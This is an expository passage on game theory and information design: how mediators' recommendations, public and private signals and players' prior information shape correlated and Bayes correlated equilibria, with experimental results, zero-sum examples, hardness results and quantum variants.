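Each participant played either a game with complements or a game with substitutes. Not working paid 170 points in both games. Subtracting 170 from each payoff and dividing by 100 gives x = 0.1 and e = 0.3 for complements, and x = 0.9 and e = −0.5 for substitutes. In both games, working together on an easy project paid 40 points more than not working, and working alone on a difficult one paid 100 points less.

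The computer always recommended working on an easy project. On a difficult project, the public rule gave both workers the same recommendation, while the private rule never told both to work. Each participant saw only one type of rule, but it came in three versions that differed in how often they recommended working on a difficult project. The middle version was close to the highest rate that players would obey:

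| Game | Rule | Highest rate that players would obey | Rate in the middle version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complements | Public | 57% | 48% |
| Complements | Private | 40% | 34% |
| Substitutes | Public | 27% | 23% |
| Substitutes | Private | 40% | 34% |

A second version recommended difficult projects less often, and obeying the recommendation was more profitable. The third recommended them so often that obeying lost money on average.

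Participants followed between 78% and 90% of recommendations when theory predicted that they would obey, compared with 66% under the version that recommended too much work. This supports the obedience constraints as a rough guide to behaviour, although some people disobeyed even when obeying was profitable.

The comparison between public and private signals fit the theory less well. With complements, the share of participants who worked was 9 percentage points higher under public signals than under private ones, a larger difference than predicted. With substitutes, the theory predicted that the share would be about 4 points higher under private signals, but Ziegler found no significant difference.

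Distrust of the other player does not readily explain this pattern. In the middle version with complements, obeying a recommendation to work is profitable only if the other player obeys at least 86% of the time under the public rule, compared with 80% under the private rule, so distrust should have hurt public signals more than private ones. With substitutes, a player who hears "work" need not worry that the other will disobey the same recommendation, because working alone on an easy project pays more than working together.

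Ziegler offers two other explanations. People responded less consistently to private signals, perhaps because they had to work out what the other player might have heard. They also reacted badly to being singled out for bad advice. After being advised to work on a difficult project, participants became less willing to work if the other player had received better advice, but not if both had received the same bad advice.

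In a second experiment, with 360 participants, some took the computer's place and chose among the same rules, earning more when more people worked. They chose public signals 55% of the time, more often with complements than with substitutes. Their median choice was the middle version, which should produce the most work if people obey only when it pays them to. Those who departed from it tended to recommend too much work. They expected people to follow recommendations less often when a rule recommended too much work, but underestimated how much less.

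## A zero-sum game with an unknown state

When the two firms' investments were substitutes, private signals produced only slightly more investment than public ones. The gap between private and public signals can be much larger when the players are opponents.

In the following game, player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. The state is equally likely to be X or Y, and the table gives player 1's winnings.

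| | Left in X | Right in X | Left in Y | Right in Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 can win only by playing top in X or bottom in Y. Player 2 can lose only by playing left in X or right in Y.

### Who knows the state

If neither player knows the state, top/left and bottom/right are each worth 1/2 to player 1 on average, and the other two action pairs are worth 0. In equilibrium, each player chooses either action with probability 1/2, and player 1's expected payoff is 1/4.

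If only player 1 knows the state, she plays top in X and bottom in Y. She then wins whenever player 2 goes left in X or right in Y. He cannot tell the states apart, so she wins half the time whatever he does, and her expected payoff is 1/2. If player 2 knows the state, he goes right in X and left in Y, and player 1 gets 0 whether or not she also knows the state.

We can also give each player a private signal of the state. Player 1's signal is right with probability a and player 2's with probability b, where a and b are at least 1/2 and the errors are independent. Each player does best to treat their own signal as true. Player 1 then wins exactly when her signal is right and player 2's is wrong, so her expected payoff is a(1 − b).

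| Player 1's accuracy (a) | Player 2's accuracy (b) | Player 1's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (knows nothing) | 1/2 (knows nothing) | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 (knows the state) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1 (knows the state) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Raising player 1's accuracy by 0.1 increases her expected payoff by 0.05 if player 2 knows nothing about the state, but doesn't change it if he knows the state.

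### The payoff region

Player 1 can never lose, so her expected payoff is at least 0. Player 2 can ignore the mediator and always go left, in which case he loses 1 at most half the time, so he will obey only if he expects to lose no more than 1/2. The payoff region therefore lies on the segment from (0, 0) to (1/2, −1/2).

To show that it fills the segment, we need a rule for each end. For player 1's best outcome, the mediator recommends top in X and bottom in Y, and tosses a coin to choose player 2's recommendation. For her worst outcome, it recommends right in X and left in Y, and tosses a coin to choose hers. The probabilities are:

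| Rule | State | Top/left | Top/right | Bottom/left | Bottom/right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for player 1 | X | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for player 1 | Y | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Worst for player 1 | X | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Worst for player 1 | Y | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The four obedience constraints are

- "top": π(top, left, X) ≥ π(top, right, Y)
- "bottom": π(bottom, right, Y) ≥ π(bottom, left, X)
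- "left": π(top, left, X) ≤ π(bottom, left, Y)
- "right": π(bottom, right, Y) ≤ π(top, right, X).

Under the first rule, player 1's constraints are 1/4 ≥ 0 and player 2's are 1/4 ≤ 1/4. Under the second, player 1's are 0 ≥ 0 and player 2's are 0 ≤ 1/4. The players obey both rules, so the mediator can reach every point in between by mixing the two.

The constraints also determine what the players must know at each end of player 1's payoff range. Player 1's expected payoff is π(top, left, X) + π(bottom, right, Y). By player 2's constraints, this is at most π(bottom, left, Y) + π(top, right, X). The four probabilities sum to at most 1, so we get the same upper limit of 1/2. To reach it, the mediator must always recommend top in X and bottom in Y, and must recommend left equally often in both states. Player 1 must therefore learn the state without player 2 learning anything about it.

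At the other end, player 1 never wins, so the left sides of her two constraints are zero. The right sides must then be zero too, so player 2 always goes right in X and left in Y. He has to know the state to do this, whatever player 1 knows.

Both rules produce each of the four action pairs with probability 1/4, and so do two uninformed players who each choose an action by tossing a fair coin. An observer who saw only the actions could not tell whether player 1's expected payoff was 0, 1/4 or 1/2.

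The same method works for any two-player zero-sum game with an unknown state. Player 1's possible payoffs range from what she gets when only player 2 knows the state to what she gets when only she knows it. The lower limit holds because she can always ignore the mediator and randomise as she would against an opponent who knew the state, and an opponent who knows less cannot reduce her payoff further. The same reasoning for player 2 gives the upper limit.

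### What public signals can do

Suppose both players see a message and believe afterward that the state is X with probability m. Top/left is worth m to player 1, bottom/right is worth 1 − m, and the other pairs are still worth nothing.

In equilibrium, player 1 plays top and player 2 plays left, each with probability 1 − m. Player 1 is indifferent because top and bottom each win with probability m(1 − m), and player 2 is indifferent for the same reason. As X becomes more likely, player 1 plays top less often because player 2 plays left less often.

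Player 1's expected payoff is m(1 − m), which is 1/4 when m is 1/2 and falls to 0 as m approaches 0 or 1. The players' beliefs must average to the prior of 1/2, and because m(1 − m) is concave, spreading those beliefs out lowers her average payoff. For example, a public signal that is right three-quarters of the time moves m to 3/4 or 1/4 and gives her 3/16. Full disclosure gives her 0. By varying the signal's accuracy, the mediator can give her any payoff from 0 to 1/4 but nothing higher, so she does best when the public signal reveals nothing about the state.

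In other zero-sum games, some public information may help her. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2014) describes the general solution. If we plot player 1's equilibrium payoff against the public belief, the best public signal achieves the payoff given by the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. The graph of m(1 − m) is already concave, so here the two curves are the same.

A private signal can raise player 1's payoff from 1/4 to 1/2 because it can inform her without informing player 2 equally well, which a public signal cannot do. But if the players get separate signals of equal accuracy a, the earlier formula gives her a(1 − a), the same payoff as a public signal of that accuracy. With signals of this kind, she can get more than 1/4 only if hers is more accurate than his.

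She would also lose her advantage if the state stayed the same for many rounds and player 2 could see her actions. If she played top in X and bottom in Y, her first action would reveal the state, and he would never lose again. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied such games in the 1960s. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) restates their main result, that an informed player's long-run average payoff is given by the same concave curve that describes the best public signal. In this game that payoff is 1/4 a round, which is no better than player 1 would do if she ignored what she knows.

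### Why known payoffs leave the mediator powerless

Seven (2026) proves in *Correlated optimin* that a mediator cannot change either player's expected payoff in a finite two-player zero-sum game with known payoffs, such as matching pennies. Player 1 can guarantee v, the value of the game, and player 2 can guarantee −v, so every correlated equilibrium has payoffs (v, −v).

*A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives a related result for two-player zero-sum games. If each player independently chooses actions as often as the mediator recommends them, the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the mediator's recommendations form only a coarse correlated equilibrium.

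The argument fails when the state is unknown, because what a player can guarantee depends on what the opponent knows. Player 1's coin toss earns 1/4 against an uninformed opponent but nothing against one who knows the state. Without knowing what player 2 has learned, she can guarantee only a payoff of at least 0, and he can guarantee only that he loses no more than 1/2. The payoff region is the interval between these two guarantees, which coincide when payoffs are known.

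### The value of information

All equilibria of a zero-sum game with a given information structure have the same payoffs. The equilibrium payoff therefore measures the value of the information structure, as Lehrer and Rosenberg note in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (2003).

A player in a zero-sum game never loses by having more information and never gains when the opponent has more. Suppose player 1 receives an extra signal. She can ignore it, so she still has every strategy she had before, and player 2's options have not changed. The most she can guarantee is therefore at least as high as before. Extra information helps player 2 in the same way, and she loses whatever he gains.

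This settles who benefits when only one player's information changes, but if both change, the two changes can benefit different players. Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, determined when one information structure is at least as good for player 1 as another in every zero-sum game. This solved a problem that Olivier Gossner and Jean-François Mertens posed in 2001.

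The test uses garbling, which means adding noise to a player's signal without using any further knowledge of the state. Structure I is at least as good for player 1 as structure J if and only if we can make the two equivalent by garbling her signal in I and player 2's signal in J. This condition is sufficient because garbling her signal in I cannot help her and garbling player 2's signal in J cannot hurt her. So if the garbled structures are equivalent, I was at least as good for her as J before the garbling.

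Many pairs of structures fail the test in both directions. In the game above, player 1 prefers no information, which gives her 1/4, to full disclosure, which gives her 0. If she and player 2 swapped roles, she would prefer full disclosure. Gossner and Mertens (2020) prove in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* that two structures give the same payoffs in every zero-sum game only if they are equivalent as information.

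Outside zero-sum games, better information can make a player worse off. Dughmi illustrates this with George Akerlof's used-car market. A car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth $800 to the seller and $1,000 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to either.

Suppose the price is $450 and each side can accept or refuse. If neither knows the car's quality, it is worth $400 on average to the seller and $500 to the buyer, so both accept and gain $50 on average. Now suppose the seller learns the quality, and the buyer knows this. The seller will keep a good car, so the buyer expects a bad one and refuses, and neither side gains anything.

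The buyer had no reason to refuse until the seller became informed. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, player 2 is already doing whatever hurts player 1 most, so learning that she knows more gives him no new way to hurt her.

### Finding the best signal

A mediator can find the best public signal by drawing a graph when there are two states, but with many states the problem can be far too hard for a computer, even in a zero-sum game. Dughmi showed this with a game in which the states and both players' actions are the nodes of a network.

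Player 1, the attacker, earns 1 by picking a node linked to the state's node. Player 2, the defender, also picks a node. If it matches the state's node or the attacker's, the attacker's payoff falls by a fixed penalty, which doubles if all three nodes are the same. To help the attacker, a public signal should name a group of nodes that contains the state's node. The group should be large, so that the defender is unlikely to guess right, and densely linked, so that the attacker can easily find a neighbour of the state's node.

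The mediator therefore has to divide the network into large, densely linked groups. This is at least as hard as finding a clique, a group of nodes that are all linked to one another, that someone has hidden in a random network. Computer scientists know of no fast way to find such a clique when it is fairly small, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Dughmi's result assumes that no fast way exists.

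Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, replaced this with the more standard assumption that P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no fast method finds the public signal that is best for player 1, and no method can get arbitrarily close to the best result while keeping its running time manageable as the permitted error shrinks.

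The problem is still hard if the mediator accepts a small fixed error. *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2015) shows that, for some fixed error, finding a good enough public signal in a game of size n takes time of roughly n to the power log n, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. This result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. An algorithm in *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (2015) comes close to this speed, so little improvement is possible if the hypothesis is true.

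These are worst-case results, but Bhaskar and colleagues give a fast approximation for zero-sum games whose payoffs meet a smoothness condition. The difficulty lies entirely in deciding what to reveal, because once the public belief is fixed, a computer can solve any of these games quickly and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs.

Private signals remove this computational difficulty. A mediator that wants player 1 to win as much as possible should tell her the state and tell player 2 nothing. For other aims, it can solve the linear program over Bayes correlated equilibria, as Dughmi explains in the 2017 survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design*. The program is only about as large as the table of payoffs. Bhaskar and colleagues show that with public signals, the problem becomes even harder if the mediator cares about the players' actions as well as their payoffs.

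The linear program relies on merging private messages. Public messages are harder to merge because the players may be randomising after each one. In the game above, merging two public messages that move m to 3/4 and 1/4 would return m to 1/2 and change how both players behave.

Rubinstein also considers a mediator that lies about its rule. In the game above, suppose it promises a public signal that is right 90% of the time but always announces the wrong state. When the state is Y, both players think X has probability 0.9. Player 1 then plays bottom and player 2 plays right, each with probability 0.9, so player 1 wins with probability 0.81. The same happens in X with the actions reversed. Her payoff of 0.81 is well above the 1/2 an honest mediator could give her, but it depends on both players believing the promise. Rubinstein proves that, in general, finding a lie that comes even remotely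 close to the best one is NP-hard.

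## What the mediator and the players know beforehand

In the zero-sum game, knowing the state helped a player only when the opponent did not know it. When the players' interests coincide, a mediator that knows the state can help both, even if neither player learns anything about the state.

*Robust Predictions with Bounded Information* (Brooks, Du and Haberman, 2024) uses a game in which two players each choose A or B. In state M, both get 1 if their actions match. In state D, both get 1 if their actions differ. Otherwise both get 0. The states are equally likely, and neither player knows which one has occurred.

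If the mediator does not know the state either, the players' actions match with the same probability p in both states. They win with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever they do.

A mediator that knows the state can make them win every time. It tosses a coin to choose player 1's action, then recommends the same action to player 2 in state M and the other action in state D:

| State | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
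| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

A player who is told to play A still thinks M and D are equally likely, and that the other player is equally likely to play A or B. She obeys because the two recommendations always fit the state, so she would certainly lose if she disobeyed.

The players always earn the same amount, so the payoff region lies on the diagonal. Player 1's constraint for "A" is

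π(A, A, M) + π(A, B, D) ≥ π(A, B, M) + π(A, A, D).

She must therefore win at least as often as she loses when she hears "A", and likewise when she hears "B". Adding the two constraints shows that the players win at least half the time. They win exactly half the time if both always play A, and the rule above makes them win every time. The mediator can mix these two rules, so the region is the segment from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 1).

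If the mediator has only a noisy report of the state, and the report is right with probability m, the mediator can do no better than to treat it as true. The segment then ends at (m, m).

### Belief invariance

The mediator could also make the players win every time by telling player 1 the state and having player 2 always play A. This would change player 1's beliefs about the state, whereas the coin-toss rule doesn't change what either player believes about the state, about the other's beliefs, and so on.

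Rules with this property are called belief-invariant. Under the definition in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024), the probability that a player receives a given recommendation may depend on that player's own type, but not on the state or the other player's type. In the match-or-differ game the players have no types, so each must hear "A" with the same probability in both states.

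The 2019 survey by Bergemann and Morris describes the idea in the same way, but its formal definition rules out only dependence on the other player's type. Without types, that condition rules out nothing, so even a mediator that told both players the state would satisfy it. Only the 2024 version fits this game.

Belief-invariant recommendations can affect only the correlation between the players' actions. They would not persuade the single investing firm, which will not invest unless it becomes more confident that the state is good. In the zero-sum game they leave player 1's expected payoff at 1/4, because either player can choose an action by tossing a coin, which gives player 1 exactly 1/4 as long as the opponent plays each action with the same probability in both states.

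### Signals that inform only in combination

Suppose there is no mediator and each player has a private signal, A or B. The signals agree in state M and differ in state D, so together they reveal the state, although neither is informative about it alone. If each player takes the action their signal names, they always win.

Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that the players follow their signals. They win if both follow or if both do the opposite, which has probability

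f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂).

If f₂ is above 1/2, player 1 should always follow her signal, and then player 2 should always follow his. If f₂ is below 1/2, both should always go against their signals. The only other equilibrium has f₁ = f₂ = 1/2. Equilibrium payoffs are therefore either 1 or 1/2.

To get an expected payoff of 3/4, at least one player would have to ignore a useful signal some of the time, and that player would not want to. The same outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium because the players might have had noisier signals. An analyst who allows for these signals and every noisier version of them recovers the whole segment.

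Brooks and colleagues turn this into a general way of limiting how much the players might know. They ask when an analyst can keep the usual obedience constraints and just exclude outcomes that would require too much information. This works in every game if and only if the permitted information structures satisfy what they call individual garbling completeness. Roughly, if the players could turn a permitted structure into a noisier one by each adding noise separately, some permitted structure must let them do so without either player wanting to use the discarded information.

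One workable limit is a cap on the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the outcome distribution and the distribution that would result if the action pair were independent of the state. In the match-or-differ game, a cap of k ≤ 1/2 limits each player's payoff to 1/2 + k.

### A firm with its own signal

A type is what a player already knows before the mediator speaks. Let φ(t₁, t₂ | θ) be the probability of types t₁ and t₂ in state θ. If the mediator can see the types, its decision rule gives the probability σ(a₁, a₂ | t₁, t₂, θ) of each pair of recommendations. Player 1 now knows both her type and her recommendation, so she obeys if, for every t₁, a₁ and b₁,

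Both players know the prior ψ over the state θ and the distribution φ(t₁, t₂ | θ) of their private signals. Each player observes only their own signal, while the mediator observes θ and both signals before recommending actions a₁ and a₂ with probability σ(a₁, a₂ | t₁, t₂, θ). Player 1 therefore knows only t₁ and a₁ when deciding whether to follow the recommendation. Player 1 is willing to follow it if, for every t₁, a₁ and alternative action b₁, Σ ψ(θ) φ(t₁, t₂ | θ) σ(a₁, a₂ | t₁, t₂, θ) [u₁(a₁, a₂, θ) − u₁(b₁, a₂, θ)] ≥ 0, summing over a₂, t₂ and θ. The analogous condition must hold for player 2.

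The single firm earns 0.55 by investing in the good state and loses 1 by investing in the bad state. Before hearing from the government, it receives a good or bad signal that is right with probability q. The two states are equally likely, so after a good signal the firm assigns probability q to the good state.

As before, the firm invests with probability g in the good state and b in the bad state, now averaged over its signals. The firm invests only if it is at least 64.5% sure that the state is good, so a signal with q below 0.645 would never make it invest without the government's recommendation. In that case, the government can adjust its recommendations to offset the signal and induce the same pairs (b, g) as before.

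When q is 0.7, a firm with a good signal would invest without any advice. Its expected profit would be 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.085. To induce the most investment in the bad state, the government always recommends "invest" to a firm with a good signal. A firm with a bad signal hears "invest" whenever the state is good and with probability v when it is bad. It obeys if

0.3 × 0.55 ≥ 0.7v, or v ≤ 0.236.

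In the bad state the signal is wrong 30% of the time, so the highest b is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.236 = 0.465, compared with 0.55 for an uninformed firm.

To find the whole set, we need the constraint that stops a firm with a good signal from investing when it hears "don't invest". Adding it to the constraint that makes a firm with a bad signal obey "invest" gives

0.55g − b ≥ 0.085.

The left side is twice the firm's expected profit under the government's rule. The right side is twice what the firm would earn by relying on its own signal, which is good half the time. The government can therefore induce any pair (b, g) that leaves the firm at least as well off as it would be without advice. These pairs form a triangle with corners (0, 0.155), (0, 1) and (0.465, 1).

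The same method gives the first three results in the table for other values of q. The last column concerns two firms that each gain an extra 0.3 when both invest.

| Signal accuracy (q) | One firm: highest b | One firm: lowest g | One firm: lowest expected profit | Two firms: highest b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.886 |
| 0.7 | 0.465 | 0.155 | 0.0425 | 0.664 |
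| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.436 | 0.12 | 0.443 |
| 0.9 | 0.155 | 0.718 | 0.1975 | 0.221 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.275 | 0 |

With two firms, the limit on b comes from firms with bad signals. Such a firm earns at most 0.85 by investing in the good state and loses at least 0.7 by investing in the bad state. The highest b is therefore (1 − q)(1 + 0.85/0.7), or 1 if that is lower. Both firms would be willing to invest all the time if they had no signals. Once they have signals with q above 0.548, a firm with a bad signal would refuse to do so, even if it were certain that the other firm would invest.

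The government can still keep both firms from ever investing until q reaches 0.645, as with one firm. When q is between 0.548 and 0.645, the signals limit how much investment the government can encourage, but it can still prevent all investment.

Bergemann and Morris plot the full set of outcomes the mediator can induce with two firms, setting the extra payoff to 0.3 and varying q from 0.5 to 0.9. The set shrinks as the signals become more accurate, and its boundary has a kink that does not appear with one firm.

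### When more information shrinks the set

For one player, David Blackwell's work from the 1950s gives a standard test of which of two signals is more informative. One signal is at least as informative as another if adding noise to it can produce the other. Bergemann and Morris found the corresponding test for several players and call it individual sufficiency.

Let S and T be two information structures. Suppose someone who sees the state and both players' signals in S gives each player an additional signal. S is individually sufficient for T if that person can choose the additional signals so that they have the same joint distribution with the state as the signals in T, and so that each player, knowing her signal in S, learns nothing from her additional signal about the state or the other player's signal in S.

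Bergemann and Morris prove that an information structure S is individually sufficient for another, T, if and only if, in every game, every outcome that a mediator can induce when the players start with S is also one it can induce when they start with T. Giving the players more information in this sense therefore never enlarges the set of Bayes correlated equilibria.

One direction follows from merging messages, as in the proof that recommendations are enough. Suppose the players start with T, and the mediator wants to induce an outcome using recommendations that players with S would obey. It can privately simulate signals from S that fit the state and the players' actual signals, then recommend what it would have recommended if the simulated signals were real. If a player knew her simulated signal, her actual signal would tell her nothing more, so she would obey. She still obeys when the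 simulated signals are merged and she sees only her actual signal and the recommendation.

The signals in the match-or-differ game show why the test must consider each player separately. Together the signals reveal the state, but neither player learns anything from her own signal, so having no signals at all is individually sufficient for them. Giving players these signals therefore does not shrink the set of Bayes correlated equilibria in any game. Without a mediator, however, the signals let the players win the match-or-differ game every time instead of half the time.

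Conversely, two players may have more combined information under one structure than under another without the first being individually sufficient for the second. If player 1 knows the state and player 2 knows nothing, they know the state between them. But this structure is not individually sufficient for one in which only player 2 has a noisy signal, because player 2 would learn something about the state from that signal.

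Bergemann and Morris use the theorem to explain why information can help or hurt players. More information lets players base their actions on more facts, but it also gives them more reasons to refuse a recommendation. A mediator that already knows everything can supply any facts the players lack, so giving the players more information beforehand only gives them more reasons to refuse.

### When the mediator must ask

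So far, the mediator has known the players' types. This assumption may be reasonable if the players learn from newspapers and public reports. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a bank regulator that cannot suppress such information but can take it into account when deciding what to release. In other cases, the mediator must ask the players what they know, and they may lie.

In the earlier example, where q = 0.7 and the government uses its best rule for investment in the bad state, the government always recommends "invest" to a firm with a good signal. The firm learns nothing from the recommendation and expects to earn 0.085. If it instead claims to have a bad signal, it will hear "invest" every time in the good state but only 23.6% of the time in the bad state, so it expects to earn 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.3 × 0.236 = 0.314. A firm with a good signal will therefore claim to have a bad one to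 get better advice.

| What the government can do | Highest b | Highest overall probability of investing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the firm's signal | 0.465 | 0.733 |
| Ask about the signal | 0.345 | 0.618 |
| Neither see nor ask | 0.345 | 0.618 |

A government that must ask the firm for its signal gets the most investment overall by making the same recommendations whatever the firm reports. It always recommends "invest" in the good state and recommends it 23.6% of the time in the bad state, the highest rate at which a firm with a bad signal will still follow the recommendation. It can raise the probability of investment in the bad state (b) to 34.5% only by lowering the probability in the good state (g) to 78.1%.

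A government that cannot ask the player for its signal can still recommend a plan that specifies an action for each signal. In this example three plans are enough: "invest", "invest only if your signal is good" and "don't invest". Bergemann and Morris prove that, with one player, two actions and two states, such plans can induce every outcome that asking can.

This stops being true when plans reveal too much. Suppose the bad state consists of two equally likely versions, B₁ and B₂, and the firm has a meaningless label, 1 or 2, that only it knows. A mediator asks for the label and recommends "invest" in the good state and in the version of the bad state with the same number. The firm obeys, because investing earns ½ × 0.55 − ¼ × 1 = 0.025 on average. A mediator that cannot ask would have to send a plan covering both labels. If the plan had "invest" for both, the firm would know that the state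 was good. If it had "invest" for only one, the firm would know that the state was bad and would disobey a recommendation to invest.

With two firms, a mediator that cannot ask them their types also cannot make one firm's action depend on the other's type. Suppose firm 1's signal is right 80% of the time, firm 2's is right 60% of the time, and neither firm cares whether the other invests. A mediator that can ask could have both firms invest exactly when firm 1's signal is good. Firm 1 has no reason to lie, and firm 2 obeys because firm 1's signal is more accurate than its own. A mediator that cannot ask cannot produce this outcome, because neither it nor firm 2 knows firm 1's signal.

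### Lying and then disobeying

A player might lie to the mediator and then disobey its recommendation, which economists call a double deviation, so checking honesty and obedience separately isn't enough.

For example, suppose a mediator has seen a coin toss and one person must guess the result. An ordinary guesser wins 1 for a correct guess, while a contrary one wins 1 for an incorrect guess. Only the guesser knows which kind he is. The mediator asks him which kind he is, then recommends heads or tails at random to an ordinary guesser and the incorrect guess to a contrary one.

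An ordinary guesser who tells the truth wins half the time, whether or not he obeys the mediator. If he claims to be contrary and then obeys, he never wins. So he gains nothing by only lying or only disobeying, but if he claims to be contrary and does the opposite of what the mediator recommends, he always wins.

Incentive compatibility rules out all three possibilities. Whatever their true type, players must do at least as well by reporting it honestly and obeying the mediator as by making any false report and responding to the recommendations in any way. Double deviations, in which a player lies and then disobeys, add no further restrictions in the basic investment game. They matter once the firm can also make a small investment, because a firm with a good signal can claim to have a bad one and then invest a little when it is told "don't invest".

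### Forges's five definitions

In all five of Forges's definitions, the mediator knows no more about the state than the players do, so the players win the match-or-differ game only half the time.

Some of the definitions give different results in a variant of that game with types. Physicists call this variant the CHSH game, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt. Each player has type 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally likely. Both players win 1 if their actions match, unless both have type 1, in which case they win 1 if their actions differ.

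| Definition | How the mediator works | Best chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian solution | Sees both types and recommends actions | 1 |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | Does the same, but a recommendation reveals nothing about the other player's type | 1 |
| Communication equilibrium | Asks for the types and recommends actions | 1 |
| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | Draws a plan for each player without using the types, and each player sees only the part for his or her own type | 3/4 |
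| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | Draws the same kind of plans, and each player sees the whole of his or her own | 3/4 |

A mediator that sees the types can toss a coin to choose player 1's action and recommend the same action to player 2, or the other action if both players have type 1. Neither recommendation reveals anything about the other player's type. The rule also works if the mediator has to ask the players for their types, because a player who lies about her type wins only half the time, whether or not she then obeys.

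With fixed plans, the players must lose in at least one of the four cases. To win whenever at least one player has type 0, both players must take the same action regardless of their types. Their actions then also match when both have type 1, so they lose in that case.

Every strategic form correlated equilibrium satisfies the other four definitions, and anything that satisfies any of the five is a Bayesian solution. Every agent normal form correlated equilibrium is also a belief-invariant Bayesian solution. According to Bergemann and Morris, examples in Forges's paper show that no other inclusions hold in general.

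The mediator sees the players' types in a Bayesian solution, asks the players for them in a communication equilibrium, and does neither in a strategic form correlated equilibrium. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a Bayesian solution in which the mediator may also know things about the state that the players do not.

### When competitors will tell the truth

It is easy to get players to be honest in the CHSH game because they want the same thing. Competing firms have more reason to lie, since each wants its rivals to charge more. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) examines when an uninformed mediator can still get them to share information.

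The paper studies games in which each player's best action rises in proportion to the others' actions and the players' types are independent. Without communication, such a game has one equilibrium. Communication counts as informative if it leads to any other outcome.

In the main example, firms sell similar products and set prices. If each firm privately knows its own costs, informative communication is impossible, whatever the distribution of costs. A firm gains from its rivals' higher prices in proportion to its markup, so low-cost firms gain the most. To make firms report honestly, the mediator would have to get rivals to charge more after a report of low costs. But a low-cost firm sets a low price, and its rivals' best response is to lower theirs too.

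If each firm instead privately knows the demand for its own product, firms with high demand both charge more and gain more from their rivals' higher prices. Informative communication is then possible if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

The mediator can set a cutoff and sometimes reveal that every firm has reported demand below it. A firm that reports low demand may therefore learn something about its rivals' prices, although its report also leads them to charge less on average. A firm that reports high demand faces higher prices from its rivals but learns nothing. When the lowest demand is too close to the average, even a firm with the lowest demand doesn't find the information valuable enough to report honestly. An equal rise in demand for every firm can therefore end communication.

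No type of firm loses from mediated communication in this model. But whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, a mediator that has to ask the firms for their types achieves a strictly lower total profit than one that sees the types. The firms can close this gap by deciding, before they know what their data will show, whether to give the mediator access to it. One motivating case is RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend apartment rents.

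### Eleven kinds of correlated equilibrium

Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026), in *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states*, extend Forges's list to eleven. They classify equilibria by how the players get their advice:

- Players may receive advice that does not depend on their types. It may come from ordinary shared randomness, from a quantum state without entanglement or from an entangled one.
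- They may each put a report of their type into a device and receive an answer. The device's answers may be of a kind that shared randomness could produce, that quantum measurements could produce, that reveals nothing about the other player's report, or of any kind at all.
- They may use any of the same four devices but have to enter their true types.

If the players have no types, all eleven are the same as ordinary correlated equilibrium. In the CHSH game, players can win 3/4 of the time with shared randomness and about 85% with an entangled state. They win every time with a device that answers according to the coin-toss rule.

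Earlier examples of quantum advice outperforming shared randomness relied on entanglement. Wang and colleagues show that entanglement is unnecessary when the players' interests conflict. In their version of the CHSH game, player 1 has no type. She chooses an action and a number x, either 0 or 1, which takes the place of her type. Player 2 still has a type, and he also makes a side bet against player 1 by guessing x.

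If player 2 receives an ordinary plan, he sees an action for each of his two types. A plan that always wins then reveals x, because it assigns both types the same action when x is 0 and different actions when x is 1. Player 2 could then win the side bet, so player 1 would not want to choose the recommended x. A device that shows player 2 only the action for the type he enters avoids this problem, because that action is equally likely to be A or B whatever x is.

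An unentangled quantum state can partly serve the same purpose, because player 2 cannot measure it to find the best action for one type and then measure it again to find the best action for the other. The players can use this state to win about 85% of the time. With shared randomness, their average payoff cannot exceed 3/4 once the side bet is large enough.

Shared randomness could reproduce the device's answers in this game, but player 2 would then also see the action for the type he does not have. So the same combination of actions can be an equilibrium with the device but not with shared randomness. It is still an open question whether such a device can ever support an equilibrium that unentangled quantum states cannot.

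## When players may choose another equilibrium

If recommendations satisfy obedience, following them is an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. In chicken, a fair traffic light tells one driver to dare and the other to chicken. If each driver expects the other to do the opposite of what the light recommends, each does best to do the opposite too. The drivers can also ignore the light and play any Nash equilibrium of chicken.

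If drivers at a fair traffic light go on red and stop on green, a mediator that only wants to prevent crashes does just as well. In other games, the mediator can lose all of its hoped-for gain when players choose another equilibrium.

### Targets and roles

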